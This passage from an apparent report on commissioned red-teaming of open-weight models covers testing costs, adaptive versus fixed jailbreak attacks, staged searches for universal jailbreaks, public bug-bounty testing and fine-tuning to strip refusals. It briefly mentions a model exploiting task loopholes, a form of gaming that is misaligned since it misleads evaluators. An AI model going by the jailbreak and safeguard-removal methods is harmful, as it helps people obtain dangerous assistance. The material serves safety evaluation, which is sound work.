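Both versions also need perhaps 20 days of the company's own engineering time. The fuller version uses the Scale plan because its starting credits cover one full scan before the repairs and one after. The company should confirm that the rollover limit won't remove those credits at the end of the first month.

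In the cheap version, an outsider has three days, which is enough to criticise the test plan and check the worst results by hand, but not to search for new kinds of failure. Nobody with specialist knowledge reads the model's answers about pathogens or explosives, and the company checks its repairs only with its own scans. This is a reasonable amount of testing for a writing assistant that adds little to an existing open model, but not for a model with unusual abilities.

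The fuller version pays for a sustained attack by human testers and a second look, and costs less than half of one engineer's yearly pay, assuming pay of $150,000. It leaves out long agent tasks and any measurement of how much the model would help a person do something dangerous. Neither version includes testing after fine-tuning unless the contract requires it. An official MLCommons grade is extra, and could add $36,000 or more if the company had to become a member.

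Adding a specialist evaluation at the price of the cheapest UK contract in the table would bring the total to about $279,000. Few companies of this size could justify that for a general-purpose model. A company releasing a biology model should divide the $70,000 differently. It could cut the general tester to five days and spend the $31,200 saved on biologists, which would buy 15 more days of their time at the same day rate.

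## How thoroughly do commissioned tests search for failures?

A commissioned test usually finds the easy flaws and misses many of the harder ones. The result depends on how long the testers work and, above all, on whether they adapt their attacks to the model's answers. The cheapest packages only run a set of automated attacks, so a developer can pay for a test and still know little about how well its model would resist a patient attacker.

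### The steps of an engagement

A full engagement begins with scoping, in which the developer and the tester agree on which version of the model to test, which answers count as failures, and what kind of attacker to assume (the threat model). A teenager with one evening calls for a different test from a chemist with a month and a rented server. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the test to the attacker, because testing only simple prompts supports claims only about simple prompts.

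Software then sends the model many attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), by the makers of one such platform, argues that automation can cut red-teaming from weeks to hours, using Meta's open-weight model Llama Scout as its case study. But someone still has to decide what to look for and whether the results make sense.

When a model half-answers a question or refuses in an odd way, a human tester can guess why and try something new. Another language model usually scores the responses, and people check the serious cases. The report lists each finding with its severity and enough detail to reproduce it. The developer then makes repairs and the tester tries again, ideally with new variations, since a repair may block only the exact prompts in the report.

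The table shows what each level of spending typically buys, though contracts differ.

| Step | Automated run ($149–$500) | One tester for three days | Engagement of two to four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Customer chooses from a menu | Tester criticises the customer's plan | Tester and customer write a threat model |
| Automated attacks | Yes | Customer usually runs them | Yes |
| Human attack that adapts | No | A few hours | Much of the time |
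| Scoring | By software | Tester checks the worst results | By software, with human checks |
| Report | Ranked list of successful attacks | Short note | Findings the developer can reproduce |
| Retest | Another paid run | No | Sometimes included |

Automated packages leave out a threat model, attacks by human testers and human review of the scores. Some sellers offer human review for an extra fee. It is probably the best small addition, because a developer that trusts a wrong score may spend time fixing the wrong problem.

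### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test sends the same prompts whatever the model replies, while an adaptive attacker uses each reply to improve the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

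The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. Their results don't show what an attacker with $100 could do, but they are evidence that a developer shouldn't judge a defence by attacks its inventors already knew about. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) likewise concludes that fixed, single-prompt tests substantially overestimate how robust a defence is in practice.

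Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks over longer conversations on 15 closed models. They work at Cisco, which sells defences against these attacks and so benefits if models look vulnerable. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 conversational attacks (6,986 across all models), in which the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for seven of the models.

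| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations. The sampling error for GPT-5.4's conversation score is about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap.

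Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts, which is surprising because an attacker could open a conversation with the single prompt that works. This is probably because Cisco used different attacks in the two tests. The figures therefore don't isolate the effect of adding more turns, and a buyer needs both kinds of test. Conley and Chang used Cisco's labels of which attacks had succeeded without rechecking them. They also deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users would see a harmful answer.

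Switching reasoning on halved Grok's failures in conversations. People who download an open model choose such settings themselves, so its developer should have the tester try the least safe setting they are likely to choose.

### Human and automated attackers

The largest comparison of human and automated attackers favours automation, but comes from a company that sells it. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles run by Dreadnode, their employer. In each puzzle, players tried to make a language model break a rule. People who used any automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. On some of the more creative puzzles, successful manual players were about five times faster.

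Automation may not have caused the higher success rate. Players chose their own methods, and those who can write attack software may be better at the puzzles anyway. The researchers also counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so some of the advantage may come from persistence. Players also learned immediately whether they had solved a puzzle, while real testers often have to judge whether an answer is harmful.

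Other evidence favours skilled people. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who beat the defences in every scenario they attacked, while fixed attacks succeeded in none. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists the importance of people among the main lessons from Microsoft's red-teaming.

Human testing can also show whether a repair worked. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers attacked GPT-5-Mini and a version trained to be more robust, refining their attacks as they went. They earned a share of a bounty, usually $510, when they succeeded. The training cut their success rate from 36.2% of tasks, with an average of 33 attempts per task, to 11.7%, with an average of 52. Only about 0.4% of individual attempts on the improved version succeeded, so at that rate a tester who gave up after ten attempts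 would find nothing 96% of the time.

A developer with little money should use software to try a wide range of attacks and pay a person to investigate what it finds. Hiring someone to type in well-known attacks by hand would waste the tester's time, which is the most expensive part of the test.

### What it costs to break a frontier model

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that tests safeguards, has put prices on jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. They looked for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

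The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. They also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were less technical but plainly malicious.

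Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per field. Combinations that worked on at least half of these were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72. The results cover only the combinations that reached the last stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
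|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert and random search succeeded in much the same places, which suggests that the expert was better at exploiting known weak points and didn't discover new ones. However, the expert chose from the same 67 techniques, so the test left little room for invention.

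The two lower prices are averages, the money spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, tests the survivors on 103 requests in all, and stops at the first success. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R

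where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that survive the first check, N is the number of combinations, W is the number expected to pass both checks, and R is a correction for near-duplicates. If no combination works, W is close to zero and the formula gives no useful answer. The researchers then set W to about 3, using the same rule of three that applies to a clean benchmark result. This produces the figure of $14,200. They are 95% confident that an attacker using this method would have to spend at least that much, if a universal jailbreak exists at all.

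The price depends greatly on what kind of attacker is assumed. For Grok 4.5 in cyber, FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24. The formula gives $206, and an attacker who skipped the quick check would need $954. All three prices are for attackers who already have FAR.AI's software, which took a team of researchers to build, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

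The scoring software also missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks in a sample of 600 human-checked replies, while wrongly flagging only 2.3% of the harmless ones. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The zeros for the other two are more believable, since the human checkers found no true jailbreaks among 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models.

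The largest gap is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It left out methods that adapt to a particular model, which are often the most effective against well-defended models, because they are expensive to run at this scale. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

All four models are hosted, usually with filters that the developer of a downloadable model can't rely on. A small developer could still use the three-stage design, which reserves most of the budget for attacks that have already shown promise.

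### A public test of an open model

A small developer can also invite the public to attack its model. The best-documented example took place in August 2024, when AI Village, a volunteer group at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, held a two-day test of Ai2's open model OLMo. Dreadnode supplied the testing interface and Bugcrowd handled the reports. Humane Intelligence had helped to organise the previous year's event, where 2,244 people tested models from eight companies, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

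*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. That averages $37 per report, not counting the time of everyone who ran the event and judged the entries.

Participants had to show that OLMo didn't behave as described in its model card, the document that says what a model is for and how well it works. The organisers had deliberately made this card too ambitious. One bad answer wasn't enough, because language models answer partly at random. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* explains that participants had to prove their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

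Many hackers were used to proving a flaw with a single example, and the judges sent most early reports back. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. People then mass-produced jailbreaks to collect the $50, so the judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks that evening. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to write systematic reports and earned $2,350.

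After a policy researcher showed during the event that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, Ai2 changed the model card to exclude that use. While processing reports, the judges found a mistake in the set-up. When OLMo's separate safety filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, which made jailbreaks easier. This mistake would not have affected anyone who downloaded OLMo without the filter, but they would also have lacked the filter's protection.

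McGregor and colleagues advise developers to write down what a model is meant to do before inviting anyone to test it, since nobody can report a departure from an unstated purpose. They also recommend defining a systematic flaw in advance and limiting the rewards for single examples. Developers need judges who understand the subject, and the OLMo panel could consult legal experts, among others. They advise organisations that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider forbidding that use. The organisers had only three months to prepare and joined together four pieces of software, so much of the event depended on judges talking to participants face to face, which an online contest wouldn't allow.

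### How much a clean report rules out

Suppose a model has a flaw that takes a tester 100 hours to find on average, and that the chance of finding it is the same in every hour. The probability of missing it in t hours is then exp(−t/100). One person testing for two weeks, or 80 hours, has about a 45% chance of missing it. If 1,000 people each use the model for ten hours after release, the chance that they all miss it is exp(−100), which is practically zero.

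The table extends the example to flaws that are easier or harder to find. Its three-day and 20-day columns match the smaller and larger budgets for a company of 15 people.

| Average time needed to find the flaw | Missed in 3 days (24 hours) | Missed in 80 hours | Missed in 20 days (160 hours) | Missed in 10,000 hours of public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9% | 0.03% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
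| 100 hours | 79% | 45% | 20% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 hours | 98% | 92% | 85% | 0.005% |

A model may also have many flaws. If it has ten separate flaws that each take an average of 100 hours to find, an 80-hour test would miss four or five on average and have only about a 0.3% chance of finding all ten.

By the same arithmetic, if 80 hours of testing find nothing, the developer can be 95% confident that flaws within this tester's ability would take more than about 27 hours to find, on average. The calculation does not cover flaws the tester had no means of finding, such as those only a chemist would recognise.

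Real testing doesn't fit the formula exactly. Testers repeat themselves, so their 80th hour is probably less productive than their first. Most public users aren't trying to break the model, though the few who are can use software to keep trying all night. Flaws also vary widely in difficulty, judging by Dreadnode's puzzles, where about 28% of attempts on the easiest puzzle succeeded but only 0.03% on the hardest. At those rates, ten attempts would miss the easy flaw about 4% of the time, while 1,000 attempts would miss the hard one about 74% of the time.

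A short test is useful even if the public will eventually find every flaw it misses, because it lets the developer fix the flaws that the most people would otherwise find, including people with no skill and little determination. In the table, three days of testing have a 91% chance of catching a flaw that takes ten hours to find on average. FAR.AI says that some successful attacks on Grok and Gemini used components that anyone could find in about 15 minutes of searching, and that defences already exist for every weakness it found.

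Small models probably have many such flaws. TELUS Digital's *620,000 AI attacks* covers 34 models and reports that those with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed to resist 86% of attacks, while the best models failed about 1% of the time. TELUS Digital sells safety testing, so it benefits from reporting high failure rates. Even if the true figure were half as high, a developer of a small model would learn a lot from a cheap scan. As the model improves, the scan reveals less and paying human testers becomes more worthwhile. All this assumes that the attacker doesn't modify the weights, since someone who can may not need a jailbreak.

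### What the report should disclose

A finding of "no serious problems" is nearly useless unless the report describes what the testers tried. OpenAI's guidance recommends starting with the claim being tested. A test may measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models, and each purpose needs a different set-up. The report should describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the methods, the budget, and the checks for misleading results.

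Test results can keep changing as the testing budget grows. OpenAI cites a UK government test in which raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance in simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability. A developer reading a commercial report should check whether the testers were still finding new flaws when their budget ran out.

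Reviewing the results can change them just as much. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded tasks where the model had exploited a loophole instead of doing the work.

Governments have published advice too, but it covers less of what a buyer of red-teaming needs. Government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its *Best Practice* in July 2026. The document covers only automated evaluations and explicitly excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results. Its advice on records still applies. Testers should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the automatic judge's verdicts, note the model version and settings, and compare the judge with human ratings on a sample. The network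 also warns that a model can perform badly because its hosting is set up wrongly. This is a particular risk for a small developer that hosts its own model for the test, since a broken model may look safe.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion article from Canada, fills part of the gap by asking evaluators to state the limits of their results and any conflicts of interest, neither of which is on OpenAI's list of required details. It also asks for a range around almost every score.

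The table turns this advice into a checklist for a developer with an open-weight model.

| The report should state | Useful example |
|---|---|
| The claim | "Resists common public jailbreaks", not "safe" |
| What was tested | The exact weights file, the settings, and whether any filters were on |
| The effort | People, hours, attempts and computing budget |
| The attacks | Whether testers adapted to the answers, and whether they changed the weights |
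| The scoring | Who or what judged the answers, and how often people disagreed |
| The uncertainty | A range for each success rate |
| The gaps | Harms, languages and uses that nobody tested |
| The interests | Who chose and paid the tester |

A small developer can't expect all of this for $149. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises French advice for evaluators with few resources. They should identify the decision the test will inform, start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile, and state the limits clearly. A two-page report from a test run this way is more useful than a long list of blocked prompts.

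The developer needs the full details of every successful attack, but the public report should leave out anything that would help someone repeat it. ISED recommends giving sensitive findings only to the developer and to trusted bodies such as government institutes. With an open-weight model, the details may have to stay private for as long as people use unrepaired copies.

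## Do outside testers examine what people can do once they hold the weights?

Outside testers usually do not examine what people can do once they hold the weights. In most outside tests, testers send prompts to a model as its developer released it, but people who download the weights can retrain the model first. The clearest precedent for a fuller test is OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, in which the company fine-tuned its own open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to criticise the work. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Small developers have paid for careful tests of unmodified models, but no commercial tester appears to advertise tests of modified ones.

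### Why a jailbreak test answers the wrong question

A jailbreak test measures how well a model refuses, which no longer matters once someone has trained the refusals away.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked gpt-oss long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score reflected how reliably it refused rather than how much it knew. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above 20%, the researchers' rough baseline for human experts.

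*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, found that refusals could be removed from every model tested. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, the size that many small developers release. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full, specific and convincing help). They counted only modified models that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 could be modified to score above 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were just as easy to modify.

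Five of the 21 had special training to resist this. A defence called TAR gave the best result, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general test score from about 45% to 18%. Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have usually broken them within a few hundred. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars, although collecting suitable training data could take longer.

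Tse and colleagues note that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. Thousands of such models are already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most users won't remove safeguards themselves, but they can download a model that someone else has modified. Safeguards can also weaken by accident, since Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

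Filtering the training data is more promising, but it also needs testing. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss and found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues describe another model that knew little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. A tester should therefore let a filtered model look things up.

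### What a fitting test contains

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to cover malicious fine-tuning. No standard procedure for testing this exists yet, but a useful test would have four parts.

| Part | What it measures | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test without refusals | What the model can do when it always tries to help | How often it still refused, and whether it lost general ability |
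| Further training on harmful material | How much more a determined group could get out of it | The money, skill and data the testers assumed |
| Comparison with public models | Whether the release would give anyone a new ability | Which models, and whether the testers modified those as well |
| Durability check | How long built-in protections last | The cheapest successful removal, and how many attempts the testers made |

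The check on general ability is needed because crude fine-tuning can damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues ignored general ability and looked only for the most harmful-sounding version of one 8-billion-parameter model, its score on a general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to every request but be useless to a criminal.

The attacker's assumed budget affects the result more than anything else. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single computer, professional teams, and groups with resources like the developer's own. OpenAI tested for the last kind, assuming an attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing. A small developer can reasonably assume a smaller budget for a weak general-purpose model, because an attacker with $1 million would start from the best open model available. That reasoning doesn't apply to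 a specialised model that is the best starting point in its field.

Removing a model's refusals costs much less than training it to be better at a dangerous task, mainly because that training needs experts to prepare the material and judge the answers. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each of nine kinds of tampering, or 360 runs per model. If a run on a small model costs $20, the full set would cost $7,200 in computing. The check they used for larger models, 30 runs with one kind of tampering, would cost about $600 at the same price per run.

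### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, made two kinds of modified model from the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters. For the first kind, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and it kept its general abilities. The second kind also had extra training in biology or hacking, using the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

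They then asked whether the modified models reached "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a level that needs stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is at this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. They compared the modified models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

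| Field | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's four main tests, worse on the other three | Usually the best, by a small margin |
| Hacking | Worse on every test | Not compared |

Biology training helped, but the model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Hacking training made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

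OpenAI decided to release the weights of gpt-oss partly because it concluded that the model added little to the risk from existing open models. That conclusion is probably sound for the models of August 2025. OpenAI modified only its own model, so the comparison was more likely to exaggerate what gpt-oss added than to hide it. But the researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and that better software around the model might have improved its performance. They also had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on.

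### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an independent expert, to review its method. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers saw an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data and test software, and had an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) adds that it read transcripts from tests of an earlier fine-tuned model, o4-mini. The review came before the final experiments on gpt-oss, so the reviewers could still change them.

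The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, wrote a new test whose questions weren't online, and reported how often the model refused before and after fine-tuning. These changes made the study better at finding danger, which is the main way an outside review of this kind can help.

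OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts in every test and choose the best. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little from doing it in the rest. The second was to drop a test of laboratory procedures from the criteria for High capability because it represented real work poorly. OpenAI kept it because no other test measured the same skill. The third was a way to estimate how far an open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI thought this would reveal little.

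METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's breakdown adds up to eight. The most important disagreement was about what score would have been too dangerous. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't show them to METR or explain how it had chosen them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can check how OpenAI measured the model but not whether the result should have stopped the release.

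The review was also narrow. Reviewers could suggest only changes that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider what might happen if, for example, a biology startup retrained gpt-oss heavily and published the new weights. That startup would be a small developer and would need its own test. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions didn't change.

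SecureBio went further than reviewing and tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with benchmarks, longer biological design tasks and manual red-teaming. The modified model generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 and worse than o3. By the time OpenAI published, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 had come out and were about as capable as the modified gpt-oss in biology, so OpenAI had to run further comparisons itself.

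A small developer can't copy the whole study, because it has neither OpenAI's training software nor its collection of biology data. But it can follow the same order of work by sending outsiders a plan, revising it, running the tests, and then publishing which suggestions it rejected and why. It could also improve on OpenAI's version by writing down beforehand what result would delay the release.

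### Black Forest Labs and its image models

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, is the best-documented case of a smaller company paying for testing before an open-weight release. It calls itself a small team, but it is not typical, because its founders helped make three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how an outside company, Cinder, tested all five open-weight models in the FLUX.2 family before release. Cinder checked whether the models would produce sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. The tests used nearly 4,000 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, and people classified the results. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions so the developer could see whether its safety training was working and adjust it.

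The final models had 77% to 98% fewer vulnerabilities than earlier versions. They also had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight image models, which Cinder tested the same way. The smallest FLUX.2 models did best, which is reassuring because the company expects people to run those on their own computers most often.

These are the company's own figures, and it published failure rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, so a reader can't tell how often any model failed. A model with a tenth of the worst model's failure rate would fail on about 190 of 3,800 prompts if the worst model failed on half of them, but on only about 19 if the worst model failed on 5%.

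The larger gap is that the evaluation couldn't measure what happens after fine-tuning, as Black Forest Labs acknowledges. The company expects its protections to make misuse harder than with other models, but it has published no test of this. Further tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary filters would catch nearly all the remaining failures, but someone who wants abusive images can run the model without them. FLUX.2 models are also among the best open image generators, so a modified version could produce more convincing abusive images than the weaker models in the comparison.

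The company had used outside testers in a similar way before. Documentation for its earlier model FLUX.1 Kontext, reproduced by NVIDIA, describes outside tests of 21 partly trained versions of the open and hosted variants, followed by a final test that informed the decision to release. Other small developers would do well to copy this. Testing several versions lets a developer correct its training, and including rival models in the same test costs relatively little once it has the prompts and people to judge the results. The tests should also include a version deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave.

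### Two outside tests of Kimi K3

The testing of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is typical of what outsiders do when they choose to test an open model themselves. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment of its hacking skills.

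| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tasks, so removing refusals would probably have changed little. But the institutes reported no tests of a fine-tuned version, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. Their figures are best read as a minimum for what people could do with the weights.

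A much smaller project, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), followed in August. It compared the company's hosted service, with its filter on, to the published weights running elsewhere without that filter. The audit covered jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge, honesty and several other subjects, and included three other models for comparison. It shows that one person with access to copies hosted elsewhere can test something that an evaluation of the company's service alone would miss. But reasoning was on in the company's version and off in the other, so differences between them might not come from the filter. The audit also tested only the original weights, without further training.

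### Who will test a modified model

SecureBio has tested a fine-tuned model, METR has reviewed the method, and FAR.AI staff helped build TamperBench. These three nonprofits are the obvious ones to ask for such testing, though none is known to offer it to small developers as a regular service. Among commercial testers, Irregular and Trail of Bits already measure what models can do, so they could probably repeat their tests on a modified version as custom work. A scanning platform can also test a modified model that the developer hosts, but the scan will mostly count harmful answers, which a model without refusals will produce readily.

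Open-weight developers can give outside testers the files, so access is not a problem. The main obstacles are a lack of expertise and a lack of demand, since the usual customer wants a safe chatbot and has no reason to pay someone to make it less safe.

A developer could save money by making the modified version itself with TamperBench's free software and paying outsiders only to measure what it can do. But a half-hearted attempt could make the original look safer than it is, so the tester should see the training records and be free to try the modification again. The contract should also specify who stores the modified copies and when to delete them, since OpenAI, for example, never released the ones it made.

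### When a weak model adds nothing

Many small developers can argue that none of this is necessary because anyone who wants to misuse a model can already download a better one. This is a good argument for most general-purpose models, but Tse and colleagues allow full release only if the risk from uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions is also acceptable. The developer therefore needs some evidence about those versions, even if it comes from tests of the original model.

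A comparison supports the argument only if it tests both models in the relevant dangerous field, with their refusals removed. Public open models are the fairest baseline because a closed model, even if more capable, has an owner who can watch for misuse and close accounts. The models should also need similar hardware. If a new model runs on a laptop and an older one with the same scores needs a rack of servers, many more people can use the new one. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors their comparison left out.

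Equal scores are also weaker evidence than they look. If two models each answer about half of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5/n)

OpenAI's test of laboratory procedures had 108 questions, so the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Two models with the same score could still differ a good deal. Reducing the margin to three points would take more than 2,000 questions, though comparing the models' answers question by question usually narrows it. A small developer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If a short test shows no clear difference, the developer should report only that it found no large increase in risk.

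Even a sound comparison can mislead if every developer relies on it. Suppose ten models come out in turn, each scoring three points higher than the last on a dangerous task. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the best public score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this, as do Tse and colleagues. A developer should therefore also ask whether the modified model could give a novice serious help, whatever else is available. For a weak writing assistant the answer will nearly always be no, and an expert may be able to confirm it in a few hours.

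## Do the testers' funding and ownership affect what they report?

Funding and ownership probably affect some testers' reports, but no one seems to have published a measurement of the effect in AI red-teaming. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. False reports there fell by 80% after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

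Most of the evidence about AI testers concerns their incentives. A tester has a reason to be lenient with a paying client, but that doesn't show the tester was lenient. Evidence of bias would come from comparing two tests of the same model and finding that the results depended on who paid. Open-weight models suit this comparison because a second tester can download exactly the same file.

### When the developer chooses and pays

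Under the auditee-pays model, testers compete for contracts from the companies they will judge. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn auditing into rubber-stamping, because auditors lean towards results the client will like, sometimes without realising it.

Credit ratings are the usual warning about evaluators paid by the companies whose products they evaluate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Investors then relied on ratings that didn't reflect the securities' risk.

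A developer that shops among testers can mislead readers even if every tester is honest. An 80-hour test has about a 45% chance of missing a flaw that takes 100 hours to find on average. If a developer hires three testers to run such a test separately, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. The developer can then publish the clean report and withhold the others.

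### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they hire and pay themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state's regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked about half the plants at random (233, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the study) for a new system with four parts:

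- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate the repeat readings showed them to be.

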